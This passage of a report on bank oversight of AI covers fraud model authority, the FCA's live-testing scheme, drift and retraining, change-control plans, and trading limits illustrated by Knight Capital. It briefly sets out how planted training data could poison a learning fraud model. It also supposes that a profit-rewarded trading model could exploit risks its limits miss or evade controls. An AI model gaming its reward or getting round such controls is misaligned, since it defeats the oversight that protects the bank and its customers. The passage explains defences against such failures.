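| Action when the model suspects fraud | Can the bank undo a mistake? | Highest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text the customer to confirm a payment | There is little to undo | Wider authority |
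| Decline one card payment | Usually, because the customer can pay again | Wider authority |
| Hold a transfer for a few hours | Mostly, unless the customer misses a deadline | Action under human watch |
| Freeze an account | Only in part, since bills may go unpaid | Human approval |
| Close an account | Hardly, if the customer cannot open another | Human approval |

The law may allow a model less control than the bank would. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in decisions to close an account.

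The bank can sometimes raise a ceiling by changing the action. An open-ended freeze does much more harm than one that ends automatically after two hours unless an analyst confirms it, so the bank might let the model impose the two-hour version under human watch. The model should not be able to extend the two-hour limit.

Failing to stop a payment can also be irreversible. The bank can often recover a disputed card payment, but an instant transfer to a criminal may be gone within minutes. Requiring a person to approve every hold would protect honest customers from delay, but some victims would lose their savings. For large instant transfers, it is safer to let the model impose a short hold by itself and have a person decide whether to release the payment.

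### The FCA's AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing is for firms that are close to launching an AI system. FCA (2025) originally proposed it to help firms build confidence in their models' performance by testing them live with regulatory support. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* require an applicant to have a mature proof of concept, some test results from before deployment, and plans to launch within a few months. It must also be able to show how it would test the system in the market against clearly defined risks.

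The FCA's technical partner, Advai, is a British company that specialises in testing AI systems. Its staff work with the FCA and the firm through three phases:

1. In discovery, they discuss the system's purpose, design, governance and resilience, and identify its main risks.
2. In framework validation, they examine whether the firm's tests, guardrails and monitoring address those risks.
3. In system testing and evaluation, the firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics. The firm and the FCA then assess the findings together.

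The FCA can suspend a firm's participation in the scheme at any time, and a material change in how the firm uses the system may affect that participation. The FCA may also offer individual guidance or waive certain requirements. A firm still has to design its own stages, because the terms set no pass mark or limit on the share of customers involved, and the scheme does not certify or audit anything.

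Each cohort tests for about six months. At a 5% share, the bank in the card example would see 300 frauds in that time and could estimate the model's recall with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

The first cohort consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. According to MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative*, many of the applications concerned retail services, such as resolving debts, giving financial advice, handling complaints and helping people spend more sensibly. FCA (2026) announced a second cohort of eight firms, which began testing in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, again through Scottish Widows. Their uses include support for investors, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, customer identity checks and money laundering detection. Money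 laundering detection is closest to the models discussed here, and it has the labelling problem that makes live results hard to judge.

Before launching AI Live Testing, the FCA collected 67 responses to its proposal, 15 of them from regulated firms. The rest came from organisations such as consultancies, universities and AI companies, some of which stand to gain from more testing. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records broad support, including from firms whose prototypes worked but never reached customers. The document reports respondents' opinions, which the FCA did not endorse.

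Many of the concerns are about when a model is ready. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is necessary, and whether a model has to match the people who now do the job or be significantly better. One firm said colleagues expected near-perfection from AI even where it would outperform a person. It is better to base the threshold on the costs of each error than on a general percentage. For the card bank, raising recall from 90% to 95% means missing 50 fewer frauds a month, which is worthwhile unless it brings too many false alerts. The bank would also need a little over three months at a 5% live share to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

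Many respondents wanted firms to classify systems by how critical their decisions are and how autonomously they act, instead of by statistical risk scores. This approach is similar to the ceilings described above. Others pointed out that there is no agreed framework for oversight, including for the role of a human in the loop, and that a model in use can behave very differently from the one validators tested. Some suggested that reliably good outcomes might be enough assurance where a step-by-step explanation is not possible, and that live testing would be a good way to check this.

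Respondents also worried about who would be blamed if something went wrong. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior managers are personally accountable for their areas and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. A few respondents said that uncertainty over which steps are reasonable for AI discourages managers from approving it. A record of the entry tests a model passed and the triggers set in advance would be useful evidence that a manager took reasonable steps, although the FCA might not accept it.

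The FCA expects both cohorts to finish by the end of 2026 and plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. A bank planning its own stages would benefit most from knowing how many systems had to be withdrawn or restricted during live use, and what the earlier tests had missed.

### The FCA's report on good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published its report on good practice and areas for improvement. The report gives guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, its three main subjects are the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. Testing and explanation are not among the main subjects, which fits the FCA's emphasis on outcomes.

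*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) cites a media alert reporting that the FCA found governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a further concern about dependence on suppliers.

Each of these faults would undermine a staged handover. If nobody monitors the false positive rate, the rollback trigger never operates, and if nobody is clearly accountable, the person who notices a problem may not dare to stop the model. If a bank gets both its champion and its challenger from one supplier, they may fail together.

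Lawyers differ on how much the report helps. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the good and poor practices in the report. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* quotes warnings of supervisory and enforcement action over failings at more than 200 companies. The number of companies doesn't show how serious the failings were. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. These views are compatible, since a firm can face more questions without knowing which answers would satisfy the FCA. Law firms also benefit when clients feel they need advice.

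## Letting an approved model keep learning

Once a fraud model has taken over live payments, the bank must decide whether to lock it or keep training it. The right choice depends on how fast the model gets worse and how well the bank can check each new version.

### Why a fixed model ages

Virtual drift changes the mix of payments, written P(x), where x is a payment's features. Real drift changes the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent, written P(y|x), where y is whether the payment is fraudulent. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, uses both terms and also sorts drift by speed, into abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring.

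If customers and thieves move from shops to websites in the same proportion, each kind of payment is as risky as before, but the model has to assess more online payments, on which it may be less accurate. If thieves start buying supermarket gift cards, a purchase that used to look innocent becomes a warning sign, and what the model learned about it is out of date. Both kinds of change recur together at Christmas, when honest customers buy more gift cards too, making each purchase less suspicious again. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) adds harvests, remittance seasons and public holidays to these recurring causes, and treats drift as normal.

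The model also causes some of the drift. When it blocks one tactic, thieves try another, so an effective model may become outdated sooner than a weak one. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes several obstacles that slow thieves down. They have a limited number of stolen cards, and automatic checks block a card after a few suspicious payments. They may wait days to learn whether a payment aroused suspicion, and the system treats each card differently depending on its history. A thief with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once and avoid most of these obstacles.

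### How much performance a fixed model loses

The best measurement of the benefit of updating a model comes from 50 million online card payments handled by the payments company Worldline over 153 days. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, trained neural networks on the first 61 days and tested them on the last 70. Each day they counted how many of the 100 cards with the highest scores were fraudulent. An average of 20.5% were fraudulent with a model that was never updated, 22.6% with one retrained daily and 26.2% with the best updating method. Investigators checking 100 cards a day would find two to six more fraudulent ones daily with an updated model, within about three months of the original training.

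*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) found that losses depended on the type of model. It used IEEE-CIS, a public set of online payments. The F1 score of an isolation forest, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four later periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the fixed one but also declined. Ozechi tested each retrained version on all four periods, including earlier ones, so some of these scores come from versions a bank would not yet have had. A random forest trained with fraud labels showed no significant loss on the same payments.

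*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) also examined the IEEE-CIS data and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted between the first and second halves, but performance did not consistently fall. A change in the inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse.

Abrupt change can do much more damage. In Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions divided into 49 periods, a dark market closed suddenly in period 43. All detection methods then performed poorly, according to *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025).

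### The population stability index

Banks commonly look for drift with the population stability index. They sort cases into bands, for example by score, and compare each band's actual share now (a) with the share they expected from the development data (e):

PSI = sum over bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose that when the bank built its model, 50% of payments had low scores, 30% medium and 20% high, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

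| Band | e | a | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.06. Under the usual rule, an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. The bank would therefore do nothing here, even though the number of high-scoring payments has risen by half.

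Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis and object that they ignore sample size. In an unchanged population with B equally large bands and n cases, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (B − 1) ÷ n. With ten bands and 50 borrowers, that is 0.18. In their simulations, an unchanged portfolio of this size crossed the 0.25 threshold in 24% of trials. With 500 borrowers and a real shift of 0.1, the index crossed it in only 0.03% of trials. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a missed warning, but a shift of 0.1 is supposed to stay below 0.25, and a better objection is that nobody has justified that threshold.

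They propose that the bank first decide how far any band's share may move, and then test whether the data show a larger move. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a million payments, the ten-point moves in the example would set off the alarm.

No threshold on the index can detect a change in fraud that leaves the share of payments in each score band the same. Suppose that 950 of the month's 1,000 frauds used to fall in the high band, and the model caught 900 of them. Thieves then change tactics, and 750 of those 950 now fall in the low band. If 750 honest payments happen to move from the low band to the high band, the shares remain 50%, 30% and 20%, and the index is zero. Only 200 frauds are left in the high band, so recall can be no higher than 20%. Even if no honest payments moved, the index would be only 0.000004, because fraud is such a small share of all payments.

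The bank has to look at outcomes to notice this kind of drift. The 4,995 false alerts continue while correct alerts fall from 900 to at most 200, so precision drops from 15% to under 4%. Investigators would see this within days. But if the 750 new frauds came on top of the old ones, precision would stay at 15% while recall fell to 51%, and the bank would find out only when customers disputed the payments.

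Software can also monitor the error rate, using a detector such as ADWIN. It compares average errors in the older and newer parts of a window of recent cases, and signals drift when they differ by more than chance would explain. Dasari let ADWIN trigger a limited number of retrainings on the IEEE-CIS data. In 51 of 54 settings, false alarms used up all the permitted retrainings before the point where Dasari expected drift, because fraud is so rare that the error rate fluctuates even without drift.

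### Late labels and the pull of past alerts

A model can be only as current as the labels used to update it. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes two sources of labels in a working system. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and record which payments were fraudulent. These labels arrive quickly but cover few cards. For all other payments, the bank waits to see whether the customer disputes them, and after perhaps a month it labels the rest as legitimate.

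The quick verdicts are also selective labels, because the current model's scores determine which cards are investigated. If a new type of fraud gets low scores, the verdicts give the next version no examples of it to learn from. Relying on the slow labels avoids this bias, but the model is then trained on the previous month's fraud.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on 15 days of verdicts and another on eight days of older labels, and average their fraud probabilities:

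P(fraud) = α × P(fraud, from verdicts) + (1 − α) × P(fraud, from older labels)

They set α to one half. The table gives results for 54 million payments from 2014 and 2015, assuming that investigators check 100 cards a day and that other labels arrive after a week. Card precision is the share of checked cards that were fraudulent.

| Training data | Card precision | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
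| Older labels only | 25% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts and older labels in one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Verdicts only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Two models, averaged | 37% | 0.94 |
| All recent payments, correctly labelled (impossible in practice) | 30% | 0.96 |

The model trained on verdicts does well on the riskiest cards, which resemble its training data, but is the worst at ranking payments in general. Training one model on all the labels wastes the verdicts, because the older labels vastly outnumber them. Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are rare in it. Doing so here reduced the verdict model's card precision from 32% to 26%, probably because it took weight away from the payments most likely to be fraud.

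When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues lengthened the delay to 15 days, a model they never updated found fraud on 23% of the checked cards. Daily updates with the older labels raised this to only 24%, while the averaged pair reached 38%. Part of the difference may arise because the pair drew on more data, but the comparison suggests that a bank gains more from training on fresh labels than from retraining often. The payments came from the group's industrial partner, and members of the same Brussels research group later produced the Worldline study, so confirmation on another company's data would be useful.

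### Ways of updating

The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on a schedule, using a sliding window such as the latest 12 months of data. A short window follows new tactics more closely but contains fewer frauds. The bank can instead retrain only when an alarm detects drift. Dasari compared the two approaches in simulations that limited the number of retrainings and kept the old model in service until the new one was ready. Scheduled retraining did better after both abrupt and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 points of accuracy on artificial data. Alarms based on the error rate used up many of the allowed retrainings by reacting to noise, and the ADWIN drift detector missed gradual change. Retraining on alarms did better only when old conditions kept returning.

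When Dasari's model also learned from every case, the choice of schedule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. But Dasari used a simple linear model and supplied every label immediately, and no fraud team can count on getting labels that quickly.

The bank can build an ensemble by training one model on each period and averaging the scores, so that each new model adds recent knowledge without erasing the old. Replay mixes a sample of old cases into each batch of new ones. If the bank is not allowed to keep old payments, it can train a generator to produce artificial ones.

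Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no old cases. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and EWC makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier data. It adds a penalty to the usual measure of error, L(w):

L(w) + sum over i of (λ ÷ 2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

wᵢ is a weight's new value and wᵢ,old is its value before the update. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. Suppose λ is 1 and an update would move two weights by 0.2 each. If F₁ is 10 and F₂ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for moving the first weight and 0.002 for moving the second, so training will tend to leave the first alone and change the second.

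Lebichot and colleagues tried versions of all these methods with daily updates. The times in the table are for processing the entire stream.

| Method | Fraudulent cards among the top 100 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 20.5% | None |
| Retrain on a 61-day sliding window | 22.6% | 182 minutes |
| Continue training on each new day | 23.0% | 19 minutes |
| Replay real old payments | 23.4% | 20 minutes |
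| Replay artificial old payments | 24.0% | 23 minutes |
| EWC | 24.2% | 657 minutes |
| Ten networks with only the last layer trainable | 25.4% | 89 minutes |
| Ten networks trained to differ from one another | 26.2% | 126 minutes |

Full retraining, the updating method banks find easiest to explain to a validator, was the least accurate and one of the slowest.

### Forgetting rare kinds of fraud

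A model that keeps training on new cases can get worse at recognizing old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 monthly frauds involve thieves who take over a customer's phone number, and the model catches 18 of them. The gang responsible stops for six months, and the model trains on payments with no such cases. When the gang returns, the model misses all 20. Overall recall falls only from 90% to 88.2%, so a manager might put the drop down to chance. Thieves could also return to an old method on purpose to exploit this forgetting.

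To measure forgetting, Lebichot and colleagues tested later versions of the model on each past day's payments and compared the results with those of the version that had just learned that day's labels. If precision on one day's payments fell from 30% to 24% after a month of updates, the loss would be 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. Networks that replayed old payments, real or artificial, forgot little. The most accurate ensemble forgot more, because its training rewarded variety and did nothing to preserve old knowledge. The researchers preferred the ensemble in which only the last layer was trainable, which came second for precision and was fairly stable.

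EWC forgot the most, although its purpose is to prevent forgetting. The researchers had chosen its λ to maximise precision on recent fraud, which removed much of that protection. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits, while only slightly impairing the learning of new tasks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies a flaw in the method itself. EWC calculates each weight's importance from gradients, which can shrink almost to zero, so it underestimates how much some weights matter.

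*Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* tested forgetting on AMLworld, IBM's simulated economy. The researchers taught a graph neural network eight laundering patterns one after another and measured how much its score on each pattern, from 0 to 1, had fallen by the end. With five passes through the data for each pattern, the average fall was 0.65 with plain continued training, 0.63 with EWC and 0.23 with a replay method called GEM. GEM keeps some old cases and adjusts each update so that it should not increase the error on them.

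At the end, even GEM averaged only 0.21 over the eight patterns. With ten passes, plain training averaged 0.125, which is what a network would score if it recognised the newest pattern perfectly and none of the other seven. The test is harsher than real life, because criminals use several patterns at the same time.

On the real Bitcoin transactions in Elliptic, split into seven stages, no method's score fell by more than 0.02 with five passes. But the score amounts to accuracy, and only a small minority of the transactions are criminal, so a network could forget a good deal about the criminal ones without its score falling much.

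Other evidence favours some protection against forgetting. *Continual Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Continuous Auditing* (2021) found that, on accounting records, continual learning techniques outperformed both retraining on all the data and plain continued training. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that replay usually reduced forgetting substantially on network intrusion data.

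Replay may conflict with limits on keeping personal data. Lebichot and colleagues considered the replay of real payments incompatible with the GDPR. That is probably too strict as a general rule, since the GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long data can be kept, and anti-money-laundering law requires banks to keep many transaction records for five years. But a bank that has to keep a record for investigators is not automatically allowed to train a model on it. A bank could keep a small, well-documented set of old frauds for replay, or use artificial ones, which worked about as well.

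### Planted training data

Data poisoning is easier against a model that keeps learning. If a bank labels every undisputed payment as honest, anyone with an account can add labels to its training data. Suppose 40 payments a month match an unusual pattern, and 30 of them are fraudulent. A gang then sends 260 harmless payments of the same kind between its own accounts and disputes none of them. The share of fraud in the pattern falls from 75% to 10%, and the next version of the model may well let the gang's thefts through. Because the gang keeps the money it sends, the preparation takes time but little money beyond fees.

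*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes attacks that alter the data for one round of training to hinder later rounds as well. Its 4,480 simulations used small images and three continual learning algorithms, so they are weak evidence of how well such attacks would work on a bank.

The bank can keep payments from new accounts out of training for a few months and limit how much of the training data comes from any group of linked accounts. It also needs to record which payments trained each version. If it discovers planted data and only restores an older model, without removing those payments, the next retraining will reproduce the problem.

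### A plan for changes approved in advance

American medical device law is a precedent for controlling updates. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a significantly changed device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. In its final guidance on AI software, published in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan have three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

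| Part of the plan | Software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays | Card-fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain to support a third make of scanner | Retrain weekly on the latest 12 months, with the same features and algorithm |
| Modification protocol | Which images to collect, how to retrain, what accuracy to reach, how to release the update | Which labels to use, which tests to pass, how to release and withdraw a version |
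| Impact assessment | Missed and false findings on old and new scanners, and how the tests limit them | Missed fraud, false alerts, forgetting and planted data, and the combined effect of many updates |

If the X-ray software misses its accuracy target on the new scanner, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. Teaching the software to find pneumonia as well would fall outside the plan, because it would change what the device is for. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to changes that a provider determines in advance.

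A bank can copy the structure, but it would lack an outside reviewer like the FDA, which reads the plan beforehand and can reject it. American supervisors do not approve individual fraud models, so the bank's validator and risk committee would have to review the plan themselves and be as willing as the FDA to reject it.

*ChequeMark* (2026) contains the closest published proposal for a bank. It describes a model that detects fraud in business deposits made after hours. An alarm would go off if average performance over 30 days fell by more than 5%, or if a statistical test found a shift in a key feature at p < 0.01. The bank would then have to approve retraining on 12 months of labelled data, test the result on held-back cases and record each version in a register as shadow, production or retired. None of this was in operation when the paper appeared. The alarm for shifted features would go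 off constantly in a large dataset. Ozechi found significant shifts in 54% to 70% of features in every period, even though the random forest had not become worse.

For the card model, a weekly update might go like this:

1. The team fixes the training data, leaves out accounts less than three months old, and trains a candidate with its own version number.
2. The candidate and the current model both score a fixed regression set of 100,000 honest payments and 2,000 frauds, including at least 100 of every known type. The candidate fails if it flags more than 550 of the honest payments, or catches at least five fewer frauds of any type than the current model.
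3. The validator's software repeats the removal and repetition tests on the candidate's explanations.
4. The candidate runs in shadow for two days and then handles 5% of cards for a day.
5. After full release, separate software restores the previous version if the number of alerts doubles or a data feed fails. The learning model cannot change this rule.

The regression set is the main protection against forgetting, because the phone-number fraud stays in it even when the gang is inactive. The team should add new types of fraud as they appear but remove old ones only with the validator's consent. As with the final sandbox test, developers must not train on the cases in this set or tune against them.

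Each candidate should also be compared with the last version that validators examined in full. If the plan let the false positive rate rise by up to 0.01 percentage points per update, every weekly version could pass while the rate rose from 0.5% to 0.7% over 20 weeks. A fixed ceiling, such as the 550 payments in step 2, prevents this.

The third step matters because retraining can change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision much. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) tracked SHAP rankings from month to month in simulated card data. Even with a fixed model, the rankings changed almost five times as much for fraudulent payments as for payments overall. Monthly retraining changed them more. For fraudulent payments, it lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.68, so about 84% of feature pairs kept their order instead of 91%.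 An average over all payments would hide most of this change, so the bank should check flagged payments separately.

Ozechi found that explanations from an old model still partly describe a retrained one, but less faithfully than fresh explanations do. The bank should therefore store the explanation with the version that made the decision. If a customer complains in June about a payment blocked in March, running June's model on the old payment could produce a reason that played no part in the decision.

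Some events should end the automatic routine and bring back full validation:

- a new feature, algorithm, data supplier or kind of customer
- a wider power to act, such as freezing accounts
- two rollbacks within three months, or three failed candidates in a row
- evidence of planted data
- a new type of fraud that the regression set does not cover

A year without any of these should also lead to a full review, because the plan itself can go out of date.

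### Frequent updates or a locked model

Suppose, as an invented example, that the locked card model loses one point of recall each month. Over a year it misses 660 more frauds than a model that stays at 90%. Now suppose the bank updates the model weekly instead, and one bad version raises the false positive rate to 0.7% for a week. About 460 more honest customers have a payment refused. Even if a refused payment did as much harm as a missed fraud, weekly updates would do less harm than locking the model if there were one such week a year, but not if there were two. Since a refused payment usually does much less harm, weekly updates would in practice still be better with several such weeks. A bad version could do far more harm than this one, so the automatic rollback matters more than the update schedule.

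Updating daily rather than weekly would add little. If undisputed payments count as honest after 30 days and testing takes three more, the newest payments labelled this way are 33 to 40 days old while a weekly model is in use. Daily updates would reduce this to 33 or 34 days but require seven times as many checks. The bank would gain more by getting investigators' verdicts into training sooner, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did.

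While a model is locked, investigators can still respond to a new scam the same day by adding a written rule against it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe this as routine in the system they studied. Such rules catch only what somebody has already noticed, and they accumulate, but they give the bank time to test the next version of the model properly.

The case for locking the model is stronger in lending. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay, so a weekly update would add almost no new information, and refused applicants could receive different reasons from one week to the next. An annual update with monthly monitoring seems enough unless the economy changes abruptly. Monitoring only once a year would be too infrequent. Kurshan and colleagues found that many firms checked their AI models little more often than the required once a year, and so could miss critical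 changes between checks.

Models that detect money laundering fall in between. Criminals adapt, but the labels mostly record what investigators found suspicious, so a model that learns from them every week may only get better at predicting what investigators will flag. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* recommends recalibrating on a schedule that supervisors can audit. A quarterly update would fit that advice, especially if investigators also examined a random sample of transactions the model had not flagged. Without that sample, the bank could not tell whether the new version finds more laundering or just more cases like those the old one flagged.

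## Models that set risk limits or trade within them

Unlike a fraud model, which screens customers' payments, a model on a trading desk can commit the bank's own money thousands of times before anyone reads the first alert. Trading firms have long used limits to contain losses, and a learning model may now forecast the risk, propose the limit or trade within it.

The simplest limit is an exposure cap, such as no more than £100 million in shares. It is easy to check, but it treats a calm market and a panic alike. Value at risk (VaR) tries to correct this. It is the loss that a desk should exceed on only a stated share of days, so a desk with a one-day 99% VaR of £2 million should lose more than £2 million on about one trading day in 100. If daily returns average zero and follow a normal distribution,

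99% VaR = 2.33 × σ × position

where σ is the standard deviation of daily returns. With σ at 1%, a position of £86 million has a VaR of about £2 million.

VaR does not measure how bad the worst days are. Two desks can both have a VaR of £2 million even if one never loses more than £3 million and the other could lose £50 million.

### Forecasting, proposing and trading

A model that only forecasts risk causes harm through the people and systems that rely on its forecasts. If it underestimates volatility (σ), a desk can take a larger position without breaching its VaR limit.

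A model that proposes limits is closer to the decision. A bank can let such a model lower a limit by itself but require a person to approve raising one, much as the card bank makes it easier to demote a model than to promote it. Lowering a limit isn't always safe, though, because a desk over its new limit may have to sell into a falling market.

A model that trades within limits set by others chooses what to buy or sell, when, and at what price. It doesn't need information about the limits if something else enforces them. Most of the binding rules concern this kind of model.

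### A guard outside the model

Suppose one model both estimates risk and sizes the position, with a VaR limit of £2 million. After a quiet year it halves its volatility estimate to 0.5%, so the limit allows a position of £172 million instead of £86 million. If volatility then returns to 1%, the true VaR is £4 million, but a model that adjusts slowly will still report about £2 million. The low estimate makes the position too large and also makes its VaR appear to be within the limit. An exposure cap of £100 million would keep the position from growing beyond that amount, whatever the model estimated.

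A model rewarded for profit may also find strategies whose risks its limit does not measure. For example, a trade might earn £10,000 on 199 days out of 200 and lose £5 million on the other, for an average loss of about £15,000 a day. Because the large loss occurs on only 0.5% of days, a 99% VaR limit does not detect it. There is a 29% chance that a 250-day training history contains no such loss, in which case the trade appears to make money without risk. A cap on the loss in a fixed stress scenario would catch the problem if the scenario included the conditions that cause the large loss.

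A trading model needs hard limits, enforced by a gate between the model and the exchange. The gate keeps its own record of positions and checks every order before release. Suppose a desk has a cap of £10 million, holds £7 million of shares and has orders to buy another £2 million waiting at the exchange. The model then submits an order to buy £2 million more. The gate should reject it, since the total could reach £11 million. A gate that counted only completed trades would calculate a total of £9 million and let the order through.

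The gate also needs a stop mechanism that cancels pending orders and blocks new ones. Stopping does not close the positions a firm already holds, and it can leave a trade half finished, for example if the model has bought shares but not yet sold the futures meant to offset them. The firm has to decide in advance who will manage the remaining positions.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented failure of such controls did not involve a learning system. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The sequence of events comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings:

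1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. No second technician checked the work.
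4. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them.
5. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without end, because nothing told it that the customers' orders were complete.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too.
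7. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced four million trades. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some shares and sold a net $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no software connected that limit to the router. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff could see the positions on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits, ran late when trading was heavy and relied on people to notice a breach. A separate control on prices did not apply to these orders.

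The Knight case is therefore good evidence that a limit only displayed on a screen does not restrain a fast system, whether or not the system learns. It also complicates the advice to restore the previous version when an update fails, because Knight's previous version was the dangerous one. A trading firm should stop the system first and then decide which version to restore. But a single accident cannot show how often trading models that learn would fail, and Power Peg never adjusted its behaviour to get round a control, as such a model might.

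Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement for the 2012 failures, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

A warning that a trader can dismiss is also a weak control. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader overrode a pop-up warning. An algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest.

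### What the trading rules require

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The EU's counterpart, RTS 6, became law in 2017, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) contains the text as first adopted. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms, as the EU version does, to establish testing methods before they deploy or substantially update a trading algorithm.

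| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | No specific test | Required, in an environment separate from live trading |
| Checks before an order leaves | Credit and capital thresholds; price, size and duplicate orders | Price, value, volume and number of messages; market and credit risk limits |
| Stopping | Controls must reject orders beyond the thresholds | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
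| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds of an event |
| Review | Yearly, certified by the chief executive | Yearly validation report, approved by senior management |

RTS 6 comes closer than the EU's general rules on IT resilience to requiring a test sandbox. The firm must test that its algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. Before launch, the firm must also cap the number of instruments, orders and trading venues, and the size of positions. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on, a control aimed at loops like Knight's. Each year the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. The testing duties do not cover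 a model that only suggests trades for people to execute.

Neither rule mentions learning models. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to keep financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control", which prevents a customer from setting them. It does not expressly prevent a broker's own model from setting them, but it also requires thresholds to be "pre-set", and a broker would struggle to call a threshold pre-set if its model keeps revising it.

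ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is the most detailed recent statement on trading models that learn. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published the non-binding briefing in February to help national authorities supervise firms more consistently. It lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. On this view, a firm that retrains a trading model every week should at least consider testing it every week.

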